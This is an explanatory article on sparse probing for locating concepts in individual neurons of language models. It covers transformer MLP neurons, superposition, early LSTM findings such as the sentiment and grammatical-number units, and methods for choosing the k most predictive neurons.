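# Sparse probing for localizing concepts in individual neurons

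## Neurons, features and probes

Sparse probing is a method for finding which neurons in a neural network carry information about a property of its input. A researcher takes text labelled for the property (French or not French, say), runs a language model on it, records the activity of the model's neurons, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from at most k of them. If two neurons predict the label nearly as well as ten thousand do, those two are a natural place to start studying how the model handles French. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) proposed the method under this name in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* and tested it on more than 100 properties in seven language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations.

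### One token through one layer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. The model keeps a list of d numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. The layer's attention block brings in information from other tokens, and its MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) transforms each token's list separately. MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters in the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied.

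Sparse probing looks inside the MLP. Write h for the residual stream as it reaches the MLP, and leave out a normalising step. The standard computation, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field, is then

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \Delta h = W_{\text{out}}\,a + b_{\text{out}}.$$

The matrix W_in has one row per neuron. Multiplying it by h produces a weighted sum of the d numbers in the stream for each neuron, and the bias b_in shifts that sum up or down. The nonlinear function σ is then applied to each sum separately. One common choice, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The models in Gurnee and colleagues' experiments use GELU, a similar but smooth function. The results form the vector a, and a neuron is one element of that vector. A layer usually has several times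 as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers.

Each neuron also has its own column of W_out, call it v_i, so the second equation amounts to

$$\Delta h = \sum_i a_i v_i + b_{\text{out}}.$$

The input weights determine what makes a neuron active. The output weights determine what it adds to the stream when it is.

According to *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up MLPs, gated MLPs have largely replaced plain ReLU and GELU ones in recent models, and the most common type, SwiGLU, is used in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. Each neuron in a gated MLP has two sets of input weights. One weighted sum goes through the nonlinearity, and the result is multiplied by the other sum (*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, 2025). This product is usually treated as the neuron's activation, a convention that *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) spells out for protein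 models. Since the sum that skips the nonlinearity can have either sign, a gated neuron's activation, unlike a ReLU neuron's, can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

### Why neurons are special coordinates

A vector of activations can be described in many coordinate systems, so analyzing individual neurons requires a reason to prefer their axes over others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) provides one with the idea of a privileged basis, a coordinate system that the architecture makes special. Neurons form such a basis because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. For example, if two ReLU neurons have incoming sums (1, −1), ReLU turns these into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so the rotated axes are not equivalent to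 the neuron axes.

Nothing comparable happens in the residual stream, which the model reads from and writes to through matrix multiplications. One could therefore rotate the whole stream, build the opposite rotation into the matrices, and get a model with identical outputs but completely different coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) gives this as the reason to expect that no single coordinate of the stream means anything. The same applies to the MLP's output Δh, which is in the same space. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this matters in practice. They looked for small sets of units in Llama 3.1 8B that would reproduce the model's preference for singular or plural verbs, and the sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were neurons than when they were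 coordinates of the MLP output.

Trained models depart somewhat from the theory. In a 200-million-parameter model, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual-stream coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values, which should not happen if the coordinates are arbitrary. They ruled out normalisation and rounding error as causes and suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it rescales the update to each weight separately. A follow-up post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, compares Adam with plain gradient descent. If you rotate a network's parameters, train it and then undo the rotation, plain gradient descent produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam does not.

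The residual stream's original axes are not arbitrary, but they match across models only slightly better than randomly rotated ones. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched single residual-stream coordinates across pairs of models, then repeated the matching after a random rotation. The average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25, with a drop in every pair. However, the best rotation they found did far better than the original axes. Looking for a concept in a single residual-stream coordinate should be much less fruitful than looking in a single neuron.

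Even for neurons, a privileged basis only makes it reasonable to hope that features line up with individual neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues state explicitly that features often don't.

Papers use "neuron" in two senses. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reserves the word for a value just after an elementwise nonlinearity and uses "unit" or "dimension" for everything else. Much work from before 2023 uses "neuron" for any coordinate of a layer's output vector, which is a hidden-state dimension, and de Varda and colleagues still do. A finding about hidden-state dimensions may not hold for neurons in the stricter sense, so researchers need to check whether it does.

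### Features and probes

Gurnee and colleagues use "feature" to mean a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as text being in French or a verb being in the past tense. The field has no agreed definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues preferred "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron", partly because a network may rely on something that nobody has named yet. Barez and colleagues use the word for the structure inside the model that represents a concept, rather than for the concept itself. Probing has to use Gurnee and colleagues' definition because someone must write the labels, which means a probe can't find a feature that nobody thought to label.

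A probe is a classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts such a label. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the method's history and its troubles. The model under study stays fixed throughout; only the probe learns. The simplest version is linear, and Alain and Bengio, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), used it to measure how well a straight boundary could separate the classes at each layer of a network. For a yes-or-no feature the usual linear probe is logistic regression:

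$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}.$$

Here p is the probability the probe assigns to "yes", a is the vector of neuron activations, w holds one weight per neuron and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

A dense probe can give every neuron in the layer a non-zero weight, while a k-sparse probe can do so for at most k neurons. Two penalties on the weights are common in this literature. An L1 penalty adds λΣ|w_i| to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength, and drives many weights to exactly zero. An L2 penalty adds λΣw_i², which shrinks large weights and tends to spread weight across neurons that carry the same information.

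Plain accuracy is a poor score for rare features. Suppose a test set has 1,000 passages, 100 of them French, and a one-neuron probe marks 120 as French, 90 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its "yes" answers that are right, is 90/120 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of French passages that it catches, is 90/100 = 0.90. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.90}{0.75 + 0.90} \approx 0.82.$$

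The probe's accuracy is 96%, but a probe that always predicts "no" would have an accuracy of 90% and a recall of zero.

Precision and recall are also informative separately. Gurnee and colleagues point out that high recall with low precision can mean that the neuron tracks something broader than the label. If the 30 false alarms in the example are all Spanish or Italian text, the neuron may well detect Romance languages. If they are a mix of unrelated text, such as chemistry and baseball, it probably responds to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron tracks something narrower than the label, perhaps French nouns.

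None of these scores shows that the model uses the information. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of probing, because the probe is trained separately from the model and can pick up a property that the model doesn't use in its predictions. Probes even do fairly well on the activations of randomised networks, so a raw score means little without a baseline of this kind for comparison.

### Polysemantic, distributed, superposed

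A monosemantic neuron activates for exactly one feature. A polysemantic neuron activates for several unrelated ones. Polysemantic neurons seem to be very common in language models. The LessWrong post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recalls an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations of some 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, and only 5,203 of the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity. (A neuron can resist a short explanation for other reasons too, so the figure is only suggestive.)

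Polysemanticity, distributed representation and superposition are distinct, though people often treat them as one phenomenon. A neuron is polysemantic if it represents several features. A feature has a distributed representation if a combination of neurons carries it and no single neuron does. Superposition occurs when a whole layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

A toy case with two neurons and two features, "French" and "computer code", shows how they come apart. Let the activations be these:

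| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| French only | 2 | 2 |
| Code only | 2 | 0 |
| Code with French comments | 3 | 1 |

Neuron 1 rises for French and for code, so it is polysemantic. Both features are distributed across the two neurons. If the four kinds of input are equally common, a probe that reads one neuron classifies at most three in four inputs correctly for either feature, while a probe that reads both is perfect, because their sum indicates French and their difference indicates code. There is no superposition, because two features fit in two dimensions, and the features lie along axes at an angle to the neurons' axes. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls this the trivial kind of distributed representation, since rotating the axes undoes it.

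Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so no rotation can give each feature its own axis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. The features interfere with each other, so when one is active, its neighbours appear slightly active too. At least one of the two axes must also serve more than one feature, so superposition produces polysemantic neurons.

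Polysemanticity does not imply superposition. Gurnee and colleagues described polysemanticity as a consequence of superposition, as did many researchers at the time. Barez and colleagues are more careful, and the evidence supports them. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and later work has found that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. The LessWrong post gives the example of a network that multiplies two numbers x and y by computing (x+y)²/4 − (x−y)²/4. Some of its neurons will fire when either number is large, so they will look polysemantic to anyone testing x and y one at a time, although the problem has only two dimensions.

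### Which k neurons?

Researchers use sparse probing to find which k neurons best predict a labelled feature, and to work out what follows if k is small. Even finding the neurons is hard. A layer of 10,000 neurons contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples, too many to try one by one for every feature, so they rely on shortcuts to choose among them.

Neuroscientists distinguish three ways that cells can represent something. In local coding, a single cell represents a single thing, as with the cell that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston. In sparse coding, a small group of cells represents it, and in population coding, the activity of a whole region does. These correspond roughly to a feature in a language model that needs one neuron, a handful of neurons, or most of the layer.

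A small k can still be interpreted in more than one way. Olah borrows an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which a network has a separate neuron for every combination of colour and shape, such as red circle, red square and red triangle. A linear probe for "red" would succeed by adding up the neurons for red shapes, and with four shapes it would need only k = 4, even though nothing in the network represents red itself. In the two-neuron table, by contrast, k = 2 finds a direction that tracks only French. Both probes would score perfectly using a few neurons, so telling the cases apart requires examining what each neuron does on its own.

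## Single interpretable units in early language and translation models

Researchers found single meaningful units in language models well before transformers took over. The models of the time were recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time and carry a fixed-length vector, called the state, from each step to the next. Whatever the network will need later has to fit into that vector. The studies below all used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), whose state changes at each step t according to

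$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element, and f, i and o are gates with values between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of each old value to keep, the input gate i sets how much of the new candidate g to add, and the output gate o sets how much of the result to pass to the rest of the network. A unit is one element of c, together with the matching element of h. Because the gates act on each element separately, LSTM units form a privileged basis, as MLP neurons do.

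### Quotes, line lengths and word counts

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in two texts, *War and Peace* and the source code of the Linux kernel. They coloured passages by the value of one unit at a time and looked for patterns. One unit started high after each line break and fell slowly with every character until the next. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments, or the parentheses after an "if", and the value of another rose as the code became more deeply indented.

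The quote unit stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters. Training passed error signals back over only 100 characters, so the network never received a direct signal about quotations that long. Karpathy and colleagues suggested that the unit developed on shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones.

The evidence about individual units came entirely from looking at coloured text. The paper reports no accuracy scores for the units and no tests of the network with them removed. It does compare the whole network, an LSTM, with a model limited to the last 20 characters. The LSTM did clearly better on brackets and line breaks, which depend on text further back. This shows that the network kept track of such things, but not whether it used the units in the pictures to do so.

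Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) quantified a similar finding in *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*. They started with a toy network of four units that copied strings of a's and b's. One unit's value fell by about 1 for each letter the network read and rose by about 1 for each letter it wrote, and the network stopped writing when the value returned to zero. Given a string of 28 b's, far longer than any in its training data, the network wrote 27 because the unit's steps were not exactly 1.

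Shi and colleagues' full-sized model, trained on 12 million English–French sentence pairs, had no such perfect counter. They used linear regression on the 1,000 units of its second layer to predict how many words the model had read so far. The best single unit explained 89.4% of the variation, the best pair they found 93.6%, a set of seven 95.5%, and all 1,000 units 98.1%. This method is very close to a sparse probe, and it came seven years before Gurnee and colleagues' paper. Shi and colleagues also found that the units that score best individually may not form the best set, a problem that also affects sparse probing. In the first layer, the ten units with the best individual scores explained 86.8% of the variation, while ten units chosen to work well together explained 96.9%, presumably because the best individual units largely duplicated one another.

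### The sentiment unit

The most famous single unit of the period came from OpenAI's *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017). The researchers trained a one-layer LSTM variant with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, solely to predict the next byte. To see what the network had learned, they ran it over labelled reviews, took the state after the last byte of each, and trained a logistic regression on the 4,096 values to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

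"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" trained its classifier with an L1 penalty because L1 worked better than L2 when there were few labelled examples. An L1 penalty needs fewer examples when most inputs are irrelevant, so its advantage suggested that only a few units mattered. One unit stood out for its contribution to the classifier. The distribution of its final values on IMDB film reviews had two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A simple threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of the IMDB test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for the classifier using all 4,096 units.

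Radford and colleagues also had the network generate reviews while holding the unit at +1 or −1 at every step. At +1 it produced praise ("Best hammock ever!"), and at −1 it produced complaints, though some had cheerful sentences mixed in. They suspected that the cheerful sentences reflected the training data, which had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They published samples but no success rate, so it's hard to say how reliable the steering was. Still, changing the unit changed what the network wrote, and no classifier can provide that kind of evidence.

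The gap of 0.58 percentage points shows that the other 4,095 units add little once you have the sentiment unit. It doesn't support their conclusion that a single unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment, because the other units could carry the same information. The L1 penalty makes such duplication easy to miss because it tends to keep one of several highly correlated units and drop the rest. This is why Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, combined it with an L2 penalty when they ranked units by probe weight.

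Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, ran the missing check by training classifiers on all the units, on the sentiment unit alone, and on all units except the sentiment unit, using the original network's weights. They did this for IMDB and three collections of shorter texts: the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), Rotten Tomatoes snippets and customer reviews. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in per cent.

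| Units available to the classifier | SST | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |

Removing the sentiment unit lowered performance by less than one point on every dataset except SST, where performance rose very slightly. On IMDB, the dataset in the original claim, the unit alone scored within a point of the full set of units, but on the other datasets it scored about three points lower. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each. On SST, most of these classifiers outperformed the sentiment unit alone. A few other single units came close to it.

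The comparison with random sets is a little unfair to the sentiment unit, since a hundred numbers can hold much more information than one. None of this undermines the steering result, because deleting a unit from a classifier's inputs is different from deleting it from the network. The reappraisal does show that sentiment was not stored in one place, since the network had plenty of sentiment information outside its one unusually good sentiment unit. When Donnelly and Roegiest retrained the network from scratch, a strongly predictive unit appeared again, but with the opposite sign.

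They also found that adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test example cut the accuracy of the all-units classifier from 91.76% to 52.17%, barely above chance. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one added word changed little, but ten had the same effect. Averaging the state over the whole text fixed this but somewhat reduced accuracy on the shorter texts. The final state therefore seems to track the sentiment of the text the network has just processed, which usually matches the sentiment of the whole review. Radford and colleagues had already described the unit as an estimate of local sentiment.

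### Units for grammatical number

To choose between "greets" and "greet" in "the boy near the cars greets the guy", a model has to retain the information that "boy" is singular and not use the number of "cars". Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied how an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia, does this. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn, without first training a probe, and measured how often the model still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

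Two second-layer units had an exceptional effect. Zeroing unit 988 hurt the model only when the subject was singular, and zeroing unit 776 hurt it only when the subject was plural. Here is the model's accuracy in per cent; a dash means a drop of less than ten points.

| Sentence | Intact model | Without 988 ("singular") | Without 776 ("plural") |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
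| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | – | 78.3 |

Chance is 50%, so removing one of the 1,300 units reduced the model to guessing on the harder sentences. The gates control what each unit stores. When the subject arrives, the input gate opens and the unit stores the subject's number. The input gate then closes to keep "cars" out, and the forget gate stays near 1, preserving the stored value until the verb. The weights from the unit to the output layer push singular and plural verb forms in opposite directions.

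These gates need a signal for when the subject's clause is still open. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict how deeply nested each word was in the sentence's grammatical structure, then examined the units with the largest weights. The activation of one of them, unit 1150, rose at the subject and dropped abruptly after its verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between. Its connections to the two number units were extreme compared with all the others, strongly positive to their forget gates and strongly negative to their input gates. While unit 1150 is active, the number units therefore keep the information they have stored. The remaining syntax units showed no easily interpretable pattern.

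This account is much more complete than those for the quote unit or the sentiment unit, but even here the feature is not confined to two units. The model still handled simple sentences after losing either one. Number could still be decoded from the rest of the network without them, but only the number of the most recent noun. Ten further units in the second layer carried this short-range signal, and zeroing all ten hurt the model on easy sentences. A probe that reads activations at the subject would find short-range units that predict the subject's number very well, but the probe's score would not show that these units fail once another noun intervenes. The label "grammatical number" therefore covers two different mechanisms, and distinguishing them requires sentences designed for that purpose.

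A follow-up, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020), tested whether the finding was specific to one network. It used an existing Italian model and 19 more that differed only in their random starting weights. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, removing two units reduced average accuracy to chance, and removing fewer than four was enough in every model. For grammatical gender, removing three units brought accuracy close to chance. But what the units encoded depended on the starting weights. Of the 19 models whose top unit showed the expected gate behaviour, seven used one unit for both singular and plural, positive for one and negative for the other, while the rest had units specialised for one number, as in English.

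The account also predicted that, with so few units available, the model would fail when it had to remember two subjects at once, as in "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids...". The model did fall below chance on the inner verb, while Italian speakers found such sentences difficult but stayed above chance.

### Units that recur across translation models

All of these studies started from a feature that the researchers already had in mind or could easily recognise. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) looked for important units without labels. They reasoned that if separately trained models each develop a unit with the same behaviour, that behaviour is probably useful. They trained 18 LSTM models on United Nations documents, with three models translating from English into each of Arabic, Chinese,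 French, Russian and Spanish, and three reproducing the English. Each model saw a different set of 500,000 sentences. They analysed the 500 units in the top layer of the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence.

Their main score, MaxCorr, takes a unit's activations over many words and finds the most similar unit in any other model:

$$\text{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} \left|\rho\left(x_i^m, x_j^{m'}\right)\right|.$$

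Here x_i^m is unit i of model m, and ρ is the Pearson correlation. A second score, MinCorr, is the lowest of a unit's best-match correlations across the other models. If a unit's best match has a correlation of 0.9 in one model and 0.3 in another, its MaxCorr is 0.9 and its MinCorr is 0.3, so MinCorr is high only for units with counterparts in every other model. A third method ranked units by how well all the units of another model together could predict them, which allows for information that is concentrated in one unit of one model but spread across many units of another. A fourth, SVCCA, ranked directions in the activation space instead of single units.

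To test the rankings, Bau and colleagues set units to zero and measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. In an English–Spanish model, erasing the top 10% of units lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points under each of the three unit rankings, while erasing the bottom 10% lowered it by only 2 to 3. Erasing just five SVCCA directions lowered it by 15 points. Dalvi and colleagues repeated the cross-model ranking on translation and language models and found the same pattern. They compared it with rankings that need only one model, such as ordering units by how much their activations vary. The cross-model ranking shared fewer than 10% of its top 50 units with these rankings, and erasing units by the cross-model ranking did more damage.

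Eight of the top ten units by MinCorr mainly tracked position in the sentence. Others responded to conjunctions or punctuation. Lower-ranked units responded to adjectives, plural nouns, dates and the beginnings of noun phrases. One responded to numbers only when they opened a sentence, as in a numbered list, which is a category nobody would have thought to label.

Parentheses gave the clearest comparison across models. For each of the 15 models that translated into another language, Bau and colleagues measured how well single units detected words inside parentheses, quotes or brackets. The best unit's F1 score ranged from 0.37 to 0.76 across models, and the second-best unit's from 0.25 to 0.44. Most models had one unit well ahead of the others, though even 0.76 is far from perfect detection. Two models had no such unit, although they shared the others' architecture and used the same kind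 of text. The top two units scored 0.37 and 0.35 in one of these models, and 0.38 and 0.36 in the other.

They then tried to control translations. For each property, they found the encoder units that best predicted it in the translated word, and set those units to

$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2),$$

where μ₁ is the unit's average for the property they wanted to change from, μ₂ is its average for the one they wanted to change to, and β is adjustable. (With β = −1, the unit takes exactly the average value of the desired property.) A change counted as a success if the translated word then had the desired property. These were the best results for English to Spanish:

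| Change | Units modified | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present tense | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

The best tense result lowered the BLEU score by about 2 points. Of the 1,225 past-tense verbs Bau and colleagues tried to change, only 85 stayed in the past, but 311 ended up with no tense at all. They count this as partial success, but it could equally mean that the change disrupted the translation. Pushing a unit too far certainly did disrupt it, turning "the interested parties" into *Gran útil* (roughly "great useful"), which is singular but has the wrong meaning.

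They suspected that number and gender are spread over more units than tense, although modifying more than five didn't help. Gender may also be harder to change because most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender. To make *las partes* masculine, the model has to switch to a different noun, such as *los partidos*. The same model had a unit that responded strongly to English words with feminine Spanish translations and in the opposite direction to those with masculine ones, so a unit can detect a property well even if modifying that unit is a poor way to change the property.

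### Why these units don't settle the matter

This history is weak evidence that language models generally have a separate unit for each concept, because both the networks and the features were unusual.

The first reason is the recurrent state. To track an open quotation, an LSTM must carry that information through every step until the quotation closes, and a forget gate near 1 lets a single unit do this with almost no interference from the others. Radford and colleagues guessed that this element-by-element gating encourages features to line up with units. A transformer can use attention to retrieve information about the opening quotation mark when needed, so it has less need for a dedicated unit that stays active. Its MLP neurons also carry no state from one token to the next.

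These models were also small, with between a few hundred and a few thousand units, and some were trained on very narrow collections of text. A translation encoder with 500 units has too few to give every word in its vocabulary its own unit, let alone every concept, so finding a unit for parentheses doesn't show how the encoder represents fisheries or disarmament. The features that did get units were constantly useful during training: sentence position, line breaks, agreement, and, in a model trained only on product reviews, whether the customer was happy.

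Even a frequent concept can be spread across many units. Dalvi and colleagues used probe weights to count the important units for different word types in translation models. They found just a couple for months of the year and fewer than ten for the end of a sentence, but several dozen each for nouns, verbs and adjectives. The count seems to depend on whether the category is a small closed set of words or a large open one, and most concepts that people care about are more like the large open sets.

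The published examples are also a selected sample. Karpathy and colleagues showed the units they could interpret and didn't estimate what share of all units these made up. Cross-model correlation has a different bias, because MaxCorr gives high scores to features that at least two models concentrate in single units. Even an important feature will rank low if each model spreads it differently over its units.

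Sentiment, the best-known feature found in a single unit, is also simple to find in transformers, but as a weighted combination of many coordinates. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, a later study of a range of large language models, reports that a single direction in activation space captures most of the distinction between positive and negative, and that intervening along that direction changes the models' behaviour.

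## Methods for choosing k neurons

The units that best predict a property one at a time may not form the best set, as Shi and colleagues found with the word-counting units of their translation model. Sparse probing therefore needs a way to choose whole sets. Let a_i be the layer's activations on example i, let y_i be +1 if the example has the feature and −1 if it doesn't, and let ℓ be a loss such as cross-entropy. The best k-sparse probe solves

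$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(y_i,\ w\cdot a_i+b)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w\|_0\le k,$$

where ‖w‖₀ is the number of non-zero weights. Statisticians call this the best-subset problem. Once you have fixed the set of neurons, finding their weights is easy, so all the difficulty lies in choosing the set.

### Why nobody tries every set

Exhaustive search is feasible at k = 1. The largest model that Gurnee and colleagues tested has 16,384 neurons per layer, so one can fit a probe to each neuron in a layer and keep the best. At k = 8, the same layer has about 1.3 × 10²⁹ possible sets of neurons, and testing them all at a million probes per second would take about 300,000 times the age of the universe.

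Choosing the best k neurons is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly, even if it skips most of the possible sets. Foster, Karloff and Thaler (2014), in *Variable Selection is Hard*, credit one proof to Natarajan, who used a puzzle called exact cover by 3-sets. Given m items and a list of three-item groups, the goal is to find m/3 groups that together contain every item exactly once. The puzzle can be written as a regression problem using a table with a row for each item and a column for each group, where an entry is 1 if the group contains the item and 0 otherwise. The goal is then to find m/3 columns whose weighted sum is 1 in every row. These columns contain only m ones in total, so they can reach all m rows only if they never overlap, which means the chosen groups are an exact cover. A fast algorithm for sparse regression would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly,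 and the puzzle is known to be NP-hard. In probing, the rows would be tokens and the columns would be neurons.

Foster and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee a roughly accurate fit, even if it may use many more than k columns. These results concern the worst case, however. They also note that L1-penalised regression (the Lasso) provably works well when the data meet certain conditions. Researchers who use shortcuts are assuming that real activations are closer to these easier cases than to the worst case.

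### Scoring neurons one at a time

The simplest heuristics score every neuron and keep the k highest. Whichever method is used, Gurnee and colleagues then train a new logistic regression on the chosen neurons, so the scores affect which neurons the probe uses but not how it weights them.

Their fastest score is the difference between class means. If P is the set of examples with the feature and N the set without it, neuron j scores

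$$s_j=\left|\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}a_{ij}-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i\in N}a_{ij}\right|.$$

Antverg and Belinkov (2021) introduced this ranking in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They called it Probeless because it requires no probe, only averaging and sorting. For a feature with more than two values, such as grammatical case, they add up the differences over all pairs of values.

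One weakness is that the score depends on the scale of a neuron's activations. Multiplying the activations by ten also multiplies the score by ten, although the neuron separates the classes no better. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) applied the score to the units of a learned dictionary instead of to neurons, after dividing each unit's activations by their average non-zero size.

Mean difference can also fail on gated neurons because their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Suppose a neuron's activation is +3 on half of the French passages, −3 on the other half and 0 on everything else. Its mean difference is zero. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which used mean difference to choose MLP neurons for 113 classification tasks, split each neuron's activation into positive and negative parts. In this example, each part would score 1.5.

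The F-statistic corrects for scale. It compares the variation between class means (SSB, the sum of squares between groups) with the variation inside the classes (SSW, the sum of squares within groups):

$$F=\frac{\text{SSB}/(c-1)}{\text{SSW}/(n-c)},$$

where c is the number of classes and n the number of examples. With two classes, this is the squared mean difference divided by the variance within classes, times a factor that is the same for every neuron. A neuron whose activations barely overlap between classes will beat one with the same mean difference and a lot of noise.

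Mutual information is more general still. It measures how much a neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I(a_j;y)=H(y)-H(y\mid a_j),$$

where H is entropy. It can detect a neuron that is moderately active on French and either silent or very active on everything else, which the means might miss. The difficulty is estimating it from a finite sample of continuous activations. Gurnee and colleagues used a method from Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*. For each example i, the method finds the distance to the r-th nearest example with the same label, then counts the m_i examples of any label within that distance. The estimate is the average over all examples of

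$$\psi(n)-\psi(n_{y_i})+\psi(r)-\psi(m_i),$$

where n_{y_i} is the number of examples that share i's label. The digamma function ψ behaves much like a logarithm, so each term roughly compares the share of same-label examples nearby, r/m_i, with their share in the whole dataset. Say that half of all passages are French and r = 3. If a French passage's third-nearest French neighbour is its sixth-nearest neighbour overall, the passage contributes about zero. If its three nearest neighbours are all French, it contributes about one bit.

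### A pair that single-neuron scores miss

All three scores share a weakness, which a toy layer with three neurons can show. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let e be an irrelevant influence, such as the topic of the text, that is +2 or −2. All four combinations of y and e are equally likely. Neuron A's activation mixes y and e, B's is half of A's, and C's contains only e.

| y | e | A = y + e | B = A/2 | C = e |
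|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| +1 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| −1 | +2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −1.5 | −2 |

The mean differences are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so at k = 2 this score selects A and B. But B adds nothing to A, and no cutoff on A separates the classes, because its values for the two labels alternate. The best cutoff classifies 75% of cases correctly, for example by predicting +1 only when A is above 2. (An ordinary logistic regression does even worse. The symmetry of the data puts its cutoff at zero, where it gets only half of the cases right.)

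A probe that uses both A and C can classify every case correctly, since A − C = y. C alone cannot predict y, because both labels are equally common at each value of C. Statisticians call C a suppressor variable: it is useful only because the probe can subtract it from A to remove the noise.

A and B also rank highest on the other two scores. Their F-statistics are equal, and C's is zero. A and B each have the maximum mutual information of one bit, because each of their values occurs with only one label. A linear probe can't use this, so even a perfect estimate of mutual information may overrate a neuron for linear probing.

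### Rankings from a trained probe

A probe trained on all the neurons at once can find useful combinations. One common method is to train a dense logistic regression with an L1 penalty and score each neuron by the absolute value of its weight. In the toy layer, a mild L1 penalty gives non-zero weights to A and C and zero weight to B, since using B in place of A would require twice the weight. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) used this method to find neurons that predict whether a sentence is acceptable. The neurons were spread across many layers, with a high concentration in the last layer.

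L1 selection tends to keep too many neurons. In *Sparse classification*, Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys (2021) tested it on artificial data where they knew which variables were relevant. With enough data, it found all the relevant variables, but it still included irrelevant ones no matter how much data they added. Keeping only the neurons with the k largest weights caps the number selected, but doesn't ensure that they are the right ones.

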